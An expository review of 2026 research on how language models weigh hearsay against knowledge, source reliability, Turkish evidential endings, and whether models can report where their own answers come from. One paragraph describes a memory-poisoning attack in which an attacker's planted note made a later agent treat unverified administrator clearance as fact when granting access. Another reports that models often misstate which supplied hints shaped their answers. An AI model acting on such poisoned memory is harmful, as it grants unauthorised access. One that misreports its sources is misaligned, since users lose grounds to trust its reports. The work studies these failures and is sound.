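When a neighbour says that the water is off, you learn that they said so, which isn't the same as learning that it is off. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) takes this distinction from formal languages for access control, the part of a computer system that decides who may do what. In one of these languages, when one party tells another something, the listener learns only that the speaker said it and needs a further rule to count the claim itself as knowledge.

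A sensible rule would give a report more weight the more likely it makes the claim. Suppose a householder wants to know whether the washing machine will stop. Let *a* be the probability that it stops if the water is off, and *b* the probability that it stops if the water is on. Let *u* be the probability that the water is off before the neighbour speaks, and *q* the probability afterwards. If the remark bears on the machine only through the water, the householder's estimate moves from *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b* to *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Knowing that the water is off would move it all the way to *a*. The report therefore has this share of the effect of knowledge:

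$$\frac{(q-u)(a-b)}{(1-u)(a-b)} = \frac{q-u}{1-u}$$

If the neighbour's word raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the share is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The share is negative only if hearing the claim makes the householder think it less likely (*q* < *u*).

### Learning something and hearing it said

People don't always distinguish a claim from a report of it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) summarises the older research. In 2019 Ross and Pavlick tested 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs and found that both people and BERT, an early language model, tended to treat the verbs as implying the claim that followed. CommitmentBank, a collection from the same year, records how committed speakers seem to claims that appear in questions and conditionals or under negation and modals. Both concern whether a claim *p* follows from a sentence that contains it. Jhang instead measured how much a reported *p*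 changes a model's estimate of something else.

Each test item has a short description of a scene, a statement about the scene, and two further sentences, one that should make the statement more likely and one that should make it less likely. The further sentence came after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Models gave the statement's probability in a fresh conversation each time. The movement is half the gap between the two resulting probabilities:

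$$s = \frac{p_{\text{after the supporting sentence}} - p_{\text{after the opposing sentence}}}{2}$$

Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings on 120 or 240 scenes each. In the table, a reversal is a change in the wrong direction.

| Model | Movement, learned (points) | Movement, someone said | Reversals, learned (%) | Reversals, someone said (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
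| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 19.2 |

"Someone said that" reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 cases, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the reduction was too small to establish, and Qwen3.5 4B. In the table, reports keep 76 to 95 per cent of the effect. If a model starts by giving the new sentence a 20 per cent chance of being true, the formula above implies that an anonymous remark raises that chance to between 81 and 96 per cent. That is trusting, but not absurd for everyday remarks about a scene. Jhang doesn't specify how large the reduction should be, because the test items record only the right direction.

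The experiment also compares hearsay with knowledge, since a person can only learn what is true. No condition presented the new sentence by itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether models distinguish "Someone said that *p*" from a plain "*p*".

Jhang takes the extra reversals as a sign that reporting does more than shrink the movement. Some of them may be noise. Qwen3 8B's answers to the same prompt differed by 9.6 points on average between two runs, and with that much variation a smaller movement will have the wrong sign more often. But some reversals are clearly responses to the report. In one scene, two college football players were in a game, and the opposing sentence said that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80 to 0 per cent when it "learned" this, but raised it to 100 when someone merely said it.

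It makes sense to disbelieve the remark, but disbelief alone can't justify raising the estimate from 80 to 100. If the estimate is 0 when the claim is true and 100 when it is false, starting at 80 means that the model gave the claim a 20 per cent chance before anyone made it, which is far too high for a claim that ten-year-olds are playing college football.

Models also gave five weighted estimates for each item, and the spread of those estimates roughly measures uncertainty. In gpt-6.1-sol, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the spread was 6 to 11 per cent wider after a report than after the same sentence presented as learned. In Qwen3 8B it was narrower after a report, and in OLMo-2 it didn't change. The increases in the first five models are all under one percentage point of probability, but they are in the right direction.

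### Authorities, brothers and suppositions

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a belief, some of which name a source. For each of 3,462 facts, they wrote a false alternative in all 19 forms, which gave 65,778 items. For "The capital of France is London", the forms include "According to the World Factbook...", "My brother believes...", "I've heard that..." and "...might be London".

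Du and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and excluded two that had learned too few of the facts. After each false claim, the model answered two questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. It counted as following the claim only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. The researchers then ranked the 19 forms within each model and tested whether each form's average rank across the 16 remaining models differed from chance.

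| Swayed models more than average | Swayed models less than average |
|---|---|
| child-directed speech | counterfactuals |
| imperatives ("Remember that...") | reports of someone's belief |
| formal style | weak claims ("might") |
| appeals to authority | questions ("Isn't London...?") |
| suppositions ("Suppose...") | |
| emotional appeals | |

Models therefore respond to the source. They give more weight to a reference book than to a brother's belief, and less weight to "might" than to most other forms. Hearsay and the plain statement appear in neither column. Since the test compares each form with the average of all 19, it can't show whether models give less weight to "I've heard that *p*" than to "*p*".

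Not every entry in the left-hand column is a mistake. Someone who says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital may want the answer "London". Following a claim phrased in child-directed speech is harder to justify, because the phrasing is no evidence about capitals. All the claims in the benchmark are false, so following any of them is usually a mistake. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an appeal to authority helps a model when the authority is right.

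Instruction-tuned models mostly followed the false claims less often than base models did, and larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed them less often than smaller ones. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed most kinds of claim at a high rate that varied little with model size, except for claims marked with a source.

### Recognising a reliable source and using it

A reference book and a brother differ in more than reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, varied reliability more directly, using 132 news sites that earlier research had scored for reliability and popularity. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that one of the sites gave a particular answer, and asked it to answer again. The site's answer was the true figure multiplied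 by a third, a half, one, two or three.

The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Both are close to zero, which suggests that the models largely ignored the source rather than favouring popular sites. In comparisons matched for question and size of error, the more reliable site produced the larger change in 51 or 52 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger and newer models were better at resisting claims that would make their answers less accurate, but no better at weighing sources.

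The models' ignorance of the sites' reputations explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores. The changes in the models' answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the published scores. The 0.46 correlation may overstate how much the ratings influenced the answers, because the models could see the claim when they rated the site. An implausible number in the claim could have both lowered the rating and limited the change.

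In these prompts, the user reports what the site said, so a cautious model might discount the user's report instead of the site's claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini by telling them that a web search had confirmed what the site said, or by showing the claim as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, put each source's track record in the prompt so that models didn't have to remember reputations. In their scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact, such as who holds an object, and the prompt gives how often each has been right before. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. If the record decides a model's answer, the answer should switch too. They also varied whether several reports came from independent observations or repeated a single one.

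| Model | Identifies the better record (%) | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of independence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models can identify which source has the better record, but the effect of that record on their answers ranges from none to deciding every case. GPT-6 Sol has a perfect score for swapping, but its judgement is imperfect because its answers barely change with whether the reports are independent. Three people who repeat one observation provide less evidence than three who each made their own. Jhang cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed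 when the less credible source's claim appeared several times.

Instructions can change how much a source's record affects a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Restating the facts made the answers depend more on the sources' records, and a written principle for weighing evidence raised the effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points over a structured list of the evidence. So these models can use a source's record but mostly don't by default. Naming the speaker isn't always enough, though. In *Standing, Not Truth*, an agent choosing software packages treated one package's remark about a rival as fact, even when told who was speaking.

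### Turkish endings for trusted and untrusted reports

Those experiments test how models react to someone else's claim, whereas the Turkish experiment by Karakaş and Şimşek tests whether models choose the right verb ending when they pass a claim on. The sentences began with phrases such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water..." or "According to the lady next door, the water...", and 75 native speakers filled in the last word. On the textbook account, *-mIş* suits both because both are reports.

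Speakers did not keep to the rule in grammars, which associate *-DI* with witnessing. Of the answers with one of the two endings, 67.7 per cent had *-DI* after a trusted source and 51.8 per cent after an untrusted one. A separate group had confirmed that the trusted sources seemed more credible, but those sources are also more official, so some speakers may have been echoing the style of a public notice.

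Ten models, most of them trained or adapted for Turkish, completed 200 sentences of this kind three times each. Karakaş and Şimşek tried asking the models to fill an open gap, to fill it using the past tense, and to choose between two words. Each cell below gives the share of *-DI* after trusted sources and then after untrusted ones, with the percentage of usable answers in brackets.

| | Open gap | Past tense requested | Choice of two words |
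|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67.7 → 51.8 (71) | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5 → 88.9 (64.5) | 97.9 → 84.5 (96) | 78.9 → 66.3 (96.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B, Turkish version | 98.8 → 91.9 (47.2) | 100 → 97.8 (91) | 60.0 → 44.0 (100) |
| Orbita | 67.5 → 81.5 (40.3) | 76.0 → 57.9 (22) | 91.0 → 84.0 (100) |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.7 → 89.0 (24.7) | 88.9 → 92.1 (32.5) | 81.0 → 77.0 (100) |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Turkish version | 72.5 → 92.9 (11.3) | 60.7 → 70.4 (27.5) | 94.9 → 84.0 (99.5) |

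The other five models did worse or showed almost no difference. With the open gap, seven of the ten produced one of the two endings less than a quarter of the time, and one never did. Orbita's effect changed direction between formats. Only Gemma 3 27B shifted in the right direction by around ten points or more in all three formats, and it used *-mIş* so rarely in the first two that the pattern there is based on few answers. When models chose between two words, no effect remained significant after correction for the number of models tested.

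Another problem with the choice format is that option A was always the word with *-DI*. Novus, a 7-billion-parameter model, chose *-DI* for 98 or 99 per cent of sentences, which may only reflect a bias towards the letter A.

Karakaş and Şimşek also note that the models scored near chance in this format, at 50 to 58 per cent in most cases, when *-DI* counts as correct after trusted sources and *-mIş* after untrusted ones. But people would hardly do better. If we score the speakers' answers in the same way, 727 uses of *-DI* after trusted sources and 509 of *-mIş* after untrusted ones are correct, out of 2,131:

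$$\frac{727+509}{2131} = 58.0\%$$

That equals the score of Gemma 2 9B, which also shifted by almost the same amount as people did (16.0 points against 15.9). The clearest difference between people and these models is therefore the models' inconsistency across formats, though nobody has tested whether people's choices would also change with the format.

### Hedges and sources in an agent's memory

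Turkish grammar makes speakers choose an ending that marks the source of a claim, whereas English lets them drop "the neighbour says". Sources can therefore get lost when agents, models that work on tasks over many steps, store short summaries of earlier conversations, as they often do. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) cites an earlier finding that such summaries lost the hedge or source of 55 per cent of claims from conversational hearsay, compared with 7 per cent of claims from business email.

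Kwon tested whether the form of a note affects this loss. Each of 60 claims appeared in two notes with identical content. One put the standing in brackets, as in "The main is closed (per the neighbour; unconfirmed)." The other put it on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed the note together with seven unrelated ones into 25 or 12 words. The same model, shown only the result, judged whether it presented the claim as fact, presented it with a qualification or left it out. These are Haiku's results with 25 words:

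| Form of the note | Kept with its standing (%) | Kept as plain fact (%) | Left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled lines | 44 | 11 | 45 |
| Brackets | 21 | 28 | 52 |

Across both lengths, Haiku kept the standing in 30.3 per cent of the labelled notes and 14.4 per cent of the bracketed ones. Sonnet kept it in 56.1 and 40.8 per cent. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before testing Haiku on them, and found almost the same difference. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed notes didn't help, so length doesn't explain the difference. Labels helped both models, but writing the standing as full sentences helped only Haiku. The labelled notes did badly when sources disagreed, because one SOURCE line had to hold both sources.

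Both forms contain the same information, so a model that treated the source as part of the claim should keep it equally often when compressing either one. Instead, how often the model keeps the source depends on the form, which seems closer to what the wording account predicts. However, writers put less important information in brackets, so a model could represent the source well and still drop it for that reason.

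When a stored claim loses its hedge or source, this affects what agents do later. *FACTWASH* (2026) cites a finding that agents obeyed a hedged remark stored as a flat statement just as they would a verified fact. In a memory-poisoning test in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an attacker added an ordinary-looking note, and in all ten attempts of every run the stored memory recorded administrator clearance as a fact. A later agent used that memory to decide on access requests. The memory no longer contained any sign that the claim was hearsay, so it gave the agent no reason to doubt it.

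### Inside the model

Little of this research examines hidden states, but Karakaş and Şimşek examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Attention to the phrase naming the source differed reliably between trusted and untrusted sources in Gemma 3 27B but not in Gemma 2 9B. The phrases differ in length, which affects the total attention they receive. Attention also shows which words a model draws on, but not what information it takes from them.

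In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace conversations in which four sources disagree about a figure, and varied how one of them presented its evidence. In some versions, that source gave impossible statistics, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a proportion near one half, the interval should be about 4 points wide.

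All six models tested caught impossible statistics at least 95 per cent of the time when they reviewed the claim alone, but in conversations these statistics still added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. In one case, the consensus was about 82 per cent and an analyst claimed 49 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval looked suspicious, but its final estimate was 52 to 55 per cent.

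Pradhan and Goley also trained difference-in-means probes on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A probe trained to distinguish sound methods from pseudo-technical jargon in one professional field also worked in other fields, with average AUROCs of 0.83 on Qwen and 0.92 on OLMo. A probe trained to distinguish valid numbers from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56. They conclude that the models represent how rigorous a source sounds, but that combining sources suppresses a signal for whether a source's numbers are possible, which was detectable when the claim stood alone.

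The evidence for that suppressed signal is weaker than it looks. When the models saw the claim alone, a probe trained on public health had an AUROC of 0 on customer retention in both models, so it ranked every case backwards. Pradhan and Goley count a complete reversal as perfect separation, but a direction that marks impossible numbers in one field and valid numbers in another doesn't represent validity. It may track something simpler, such as the size or precision of the numbers, since the impossible figure was an overly high correlation in public health and an overly narrow interval in customer retention.

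Two other findings are relevant to source but don't show that models represent it. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) found that linear probes on three open-weight models could separate stories describing high trust from stories describing low trust. Tran cites an experiment in which one model's assertion in conversation shifted another model's linear representation of whether the claim was true. If this holds more widely, an assertion of *p* moves a model's internal state towards representing *p* as true. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also represents that *p* came from someone else.

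Searches found no study that probes hidden states for whether a speaker witnessed, inferred or heard about an event, in Turkish or any other language, although one may exist. They also found no study that steers a model along such a direction. The Turkish sentences couldn't fill this gap, because all of them are reports. An experimenter would need stories that vary the source and the strength of the evidence separately:

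| How the speaker knows that the water is off | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it happen | watched an engineer close the main in daylight | saw a figure at dusk bending over what looked like a valve |
| Worked it out | every tap in the street is dry | one kitchen tap is dry |
| Heard it | the city's text alert | the lady next door |

A direction for source should separate the sources at both levels of commitment, and a direction for commitment should separate those two levels whatever the source. In Turkish, the hidden state should be read just before the verb, before any ending appears. The labels should come from the stories rather than from the endings people choose, because speakers used *-DI* for more than 40 per cent of the reports and chose it partly based on trust. A probe trained on those endings could learn to detect trust and be mistaken for a probe of source.

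Steering could then show whether the model uses the direction. Pushing the hidden state from "saw it" towards "heard it" should change *kesildi* ("went off", witnessed) to *kesilmiş* ("went off", reported) without lowering the probability the model gives to the water being off. If that probability also falls, the direction encodes commitment to the claim as well as its source.

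## Whether models track where their own answers come from

The Turkish sentences about the water asked models to mark someone else's source. A model's own answers have sources too. Asked for the capital of France, it can read "Paris" in a document in the prompt, recall it from parametric knowledge or work it out from clues. A model that kept these routes apart, and could report which one it had taken, would have something close to evidentials of its own. The match is loose, though:

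| Route to the answer | Nearest evidential | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read in the prompt | reported | the model still has the report and can quote it word for word |
| Recalled | none | the fact came from other people's text, but the model may have no record of which |
| Worked out | inferred | the premises were themselves read or recalled |

A model that learns from text has no equivalent of direct evidence, because it witnesses nothing. By the textbook rule for Turkish, it would have to use the indirect-evidence suffix *-mIş* even for the facts it is surest of. People also know many facts without remembering where they learned them, but they have seen other things themselves.

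### Prompts that contradict what a model has learned

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) tested whether models answer from the prompt or from parametric knowledge when the two conflict. They first had a model complete a phrase such as "OneDrive is owned by", to find out what it had learned. Then they put a false statement before the same phrase: "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by". They labelled the answer "Toyota" as coming from the prompt and "Microsoft" as coming from parametric knowledge, and discarded all other answers. They used false completions to which the model gave very low probability, so it was very unlikely to have learned them in training.

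Their linear probes predicted the winner from activations in four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe on some kinds of relation and tested it on another. The best result was 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for chance, from a probe on Pythia 1.4B at the end of the repeated phrase, just before the answer. Probes on the prompt's first token, which comes before any contradiction, did no better than chance.

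When the prompt conflicted with parametric knowledge, the answer usually followed the prompt. When it followed parametric knowledge instead, the subject tended to be one that appears often in a large collection of training text. A probe could therefore be detecting how familiar the subject is. The first-token control doesn't rule this out, because a name such as "Harney County" isn't complete at its first token.

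Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) raise a broader objection in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. Every prompt of this kind contains a conflict, so a probe may learn how the model settles conflicts instead of where its answers come from. Most documents users supply don't contradict what the model has learned. Tighidet and colleagues had already acknowledged the same limitation.

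### One source at a time

Brink and colleagues tried to make only one source available for each answer. They took passages from Wikipedia, picked a name in each, and used three prompts to test whether the model could produce that name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in and deleted a different name. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The town is called". This gave them 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

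A linear probe that combined all the layers had a macro-F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 when it read the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 when it read the last token of the name. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms in each class, then averages the classes. Classifiers given just the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording only partly predicted the class.

The design removes the conflict but leaves another confound. In the training examples, the passage contains the answer exactly when the model didn't already know it. A probe could succeed by detecting either fact, without registering which source the model used. Brink and colleagues pulled the two apart using questions from SQuAD, a collection in which each question comes with a passage:

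| Passage supplied | Model knew the answer already | Answer appears in the passage | What the probe reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right one | no | yes | prompt, in 92 to 99.6% of cases |
| a random one | yes | no | memory, in 92% of cases |
| an unrelated one | yes | yes | memory, but with a score of only 0.72 |
| the right one | yes | yes | prompt, in 87.1% of cases |

The last row shows that the probe doesn't simply detect known facts, but it can't show that the probe was right, because either source could have produced those answers. In the third row, the presence of the answer shifted the probe's output towards "prompt" but didn't fully determine it. A more powerful, nonlinear probe fell to 0.54 in that row, which is almost chance.

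The probe also worked on conflict prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, although its training data included none. It scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the older method. Some of that lead may come from reading a later token, the first token of the answer. In these prompts, an answer that repeats the false statement comes from the prompt by definition, so a probe could score well just by detecting the repetition.

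### Re-reading, judging or consulting a trace

In *Context or Knowledge* (October 2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues examined what a model relies on when someone asks for its source, which none of these probes shows. They gave four models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B) a one-sentence document and a factual question, and told them to use the document if it was relevant, even if it was wrong. They then asked whether the answer had come from the document ("context") or from what the model already knew ("knowledge").

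| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers kept only runs that matched this pattern. That was 92 to 100 per cent of them, except for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts, where it was about 81 per cent. They then compared three explanations of the report:

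- The model re-reads the document and checks whether it contains the answer.
- The model judges whether the answer fits its parametric knowledge.
- The model consults a trace left over from producing the answer.

The table alone counts against the second explanation, since the same answer, "Paris", gets both reports. To test the others, Afendulev and colleagues edited the *key-value cache*, which stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at every layer. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they draw from it. Editing the cache after the answer but before the question about its source changes the information available to the model without changing the words of the conversation.

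If a model re-reads the document when reporting where its answer came from, changing the document should change the report. The researchers deleted the entries for "The capital of France is Tokyo" or replaced them with those of an irrelevant fact, but all four models still reported "context" every time. After a replacement, the models could quote the new document, so the edit had worked. Giving a supporting document to a model that had answered from memory didn't change its report of "knowledge" either.

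Next they took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one with an irrelevant document. They copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run into the other, but not those for the document. Now the model's report always matched the run the copied entries came from, in all four models and in both directions. After the copying, a model whose document was about snow reported "context", and one whose document named Paris reported "knowledge". Copying between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing. With longer passages from Wikipedia, reports matched the run the entries came from in 97.2 to 100 per cent of cases.

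These results support the third explanation, but the trace may not record how the model answered. In three of the four models, transplanting the question's entries alone changed 75 to 100 per cent of the reports, while transplanting the answer's entries alone changed at most 3 per cent. Much of the trace therefore seems to exist before the model writes its answer. The model reads the document before the question, so the question's entries could record that the document contained an answer. The model would then use a summary of the document instead of the document itself. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes something similar in another task, where models stored a conclusion in the cache entries of tokens that came after the text it was based on, so refreshing that text changed little.

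### Steering and clamping the trace

Afendulev and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the trace in the two smaller models. At each layer, they subtracted the mean values in runs with irrelevant documents from those in runs with supporting documents, separately for the question and the answer. They then steered new runs about other kinds of fact by adding or subtracting this difference. Steering with three times the difference reversed 98.9 to 100 per cent of reports for all four kinds of document, while random directions of the same length reversed at most 1.1 per cent. Steering with the unscaled difference reversed between 0 and 43 per cent.

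A second test avoids exaggerated changes. Suppose the direction *u* is (1, 0), the donor run has the value (5, 2) and the recipient has (1, 4). A full transplant gives the recipient (5, 2). A *clamp* transplants everything except the part along *u*:

$$v_{\text{clamp}} = v_D - \langle v_D, u\rangle u + \langle v_R, u\rangle u = (5,2) - (5,0) + (1,0) = (1,2).$$

The opposite edit transplants only that part, which gives (5, 4). Here *D* is the donor, *R* is the recipient, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The researchers did this for values and, using a length-preserving rotation, for keys.

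| Edit | Reports changed, OLMo-3-7B (%) | Reports changed, Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transplant | 100 | 100 |
| Everything except the fitted directions | 1.1 | 0 |
| Everything except a control set of directions | 100 | 94.7 |
| Only the fitted directions | 97.9 | 100 |

On the data used for fitting, the control directions captured about as much of the difference between the two runs as the fitted directions did. On new facts, the fitted directions accounted for only 12 to 16 per cent of the difference in values and 25 to 36 per cent of the difference in keys. So a small part of the cache produces almost all of the effect on the report. This is stronger evidence than most probes provide, because the edits use amounts that occur in real runs and the effect largely disappears without them.

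The same value directions also affect which source a model uses. Afendulev and colleagues used them to steer the models against their instructions while they were answering. When a document named Tokyo and the model was told to trust it, steering towards memory switched 71 per cent of OLMo's answers and 51 per cent of Qwen's. When the instructions favoured memory, steering towards the document switched 85 per cent of OLMo's answers and 73 per cent of Qwen's. Random directions switched at most 4.1 per cent of answers, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24 per cent.

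Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records that evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. The steering result fits either reading, since a model that registers a document as relevant will tend to use it. To distinguish availability from use, they kept the document about Tokyo and changed only the instructions, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. In 48 per cent of OLMo's items and 78 per cent of Qwen's, the model gave both intended answers and reported "context" when it used the document and "knowledge" when it ignored it. If the trace recorded only availability, the model would have reported "context" both times. But the instructions and answers also differed between the runs, and either could have affected the report.

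### How often source reports are right

Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs with the expected report, so they could study its mechanism but not its general reliability. Zhou, Sang and colleagues measured reliability in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) by removing the information and asking again. Their prompts included a suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Models had to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". The researchers counted the suggestion as influential if a model answered X with it but at most once in four attempts without it. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected it, or if the model also answered X in at least three of four attempts without it.

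*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares: the influential suggestions that a model names and the other suggestions that it leaves out. GPT-5.5, for example, scores (55 + 77)/2 = 66 per cent. A model that always writes "none" scores 50 per cent.

| Model | Names the suggestion when influential (%) | Names it when not influential (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 66 |
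| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 1 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68 | 10 | 79 |

None of the eleven frontier models scored above 66 per cent. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen on its own answers, with the last line of each corrected to match the removal test. They don't claim that this taught it to introspect. It could have learned to estimate how likely it was to know the answer anyway, without using any trace of where the answer came from.

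The two studies also define a source differently. Afendulev and colleagues used facts that the models could already answer correctly without a document, so a document naming Paris as the capital of France didn't change the answer. They expect the report "context" in that case, whereas the removal test would count it as an error. A person who knows the capital of France and then reads it in an atlas could reasonably name either memory or the atlas as the source. Evidentials in human languages don't settle which is right, because they mark the speaker's grounds for a claim, and a speaker can have grounds that made no difference to what they believe.

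### Telling given words from generated ones

In psychology, *reality monitoring* is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) summarises the standard theory that people infer the source from qualities of the memory, such as how much perceptual detail it has, rather than looking up a stored label.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of the ability to track where one's own answers come from, and ran it on six versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Each model was given pairs of related words. In some pairs it had to copy the second word, and in others the second word was missing and it had to make one up. It then labelled that word as external (given) or internal (made up).

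When asked immediately, every model correctly identified all of its own words. Accuracy on given words ranged from 47.9 per cent to 100 per cent, with the lowest score coming from Gemma 3 12B when the steps were spread over several messages. Some errors began with miscopying, as a model that had replaced the given word with one of its own was much more likely to misjudge its source. But even when Gemma 3 12B had copied the word correctly, it got only 53.5 per cent right in the multi-message version.

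In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about source, and the pattern reversed. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76.3 per cent of given words but only 38.5 per cent of their own.

Most of this reversal looks like a change in the default answer. A model that always answers "external" is right about every word it was given and wrong about every word it produced. The average of the two figures is 57.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that any fixed answer would give. One version of Gemma 3 27B labelled all its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated *d′*, a measure of discrimination that accounts for such biases. Without feedback, it was near zero for most models. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with values of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

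Telling the models whether they had been right raised *d′* in some and lowered it in others. Gemma 3 12B's *d′* fell to −0.95 after 10 pairs, meaning it tended to call given words internal and its own words external. Being wrong that consistently requires some information about the source, so the model seems to have had that information but swapped the labels. Llama 3.3 70B's *d′* rose to 2.3, but its confidence ratings became higher for wrong answers than for right ones more often than not.

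"Delay" also means something different for a model. A person has to remember the earlier words, but a model can normally still draw on the whole conversation, including who wrote what. These failures are therefore more like failing to find the right line in a transcript than like forgetting. The researchers left the maximum conversation length at their software's default. If that cut off any early messages, the model could not have used them. The study looked only at answers, so it doesn't show whether the cache still held information about the source.

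### Inference as a third source

Much less is known about whether models distinguish what they worked out from what they read or recalled. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether recall and reasoning share internal mechanisms. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the boundary between them as a matter of degree, defining reasoning by how much a model has to transform the information it starts with.

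Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, compared how reasoning and memory influence the answers of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They planted a false memory by training a model to give a wrong answer to a particular question, and disturbed its reasoning by inserting a hint such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'". Both methods changed answers. When the hint and the planted memory pointed to different wrong answers, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama gave the hinted answer in 37.8 per cent of cases and the planted one in 38.1 per cent.

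Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The researchers then located the heads whose activity best predicted whether the planted answer won. Replacing the activity of the top 5 per cent with that of the unaltered model restored the original answer in 87.2 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for random heads. These heads clearly affect which answer wins, but the result could be explained if they carry only the answer and no information about how the model reached it. The hint is also a poor stand-in for inference, because a model that follows it is accepting an expert's report.

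Written reasoning doesn't reliably show where an answer came from either. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning often argued for the planted answer, even though they had learned it in training. This happened less often in larger models and in those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction governs the interplay between reasoning and memorisation, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recall. But such prompts usually differ in other ways too, so a probe may be detecting those differences instead. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, using a different set of test questions for each, and the probes reached 100 per cent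 accuracy. The study attributes this to the format of the questions, since the kinds of reasoning overlap too much for a probe to separate them perfectly.

The cache experiments suggest a better test, because they keep the question and answer the same. Only the document would change:

| Document | Answer | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Tokyo. It isn't Lima. | Tokyo | read |
| The capital of France is Lima or Tokyo. It isn't Lima. | Tokyo | worked out |
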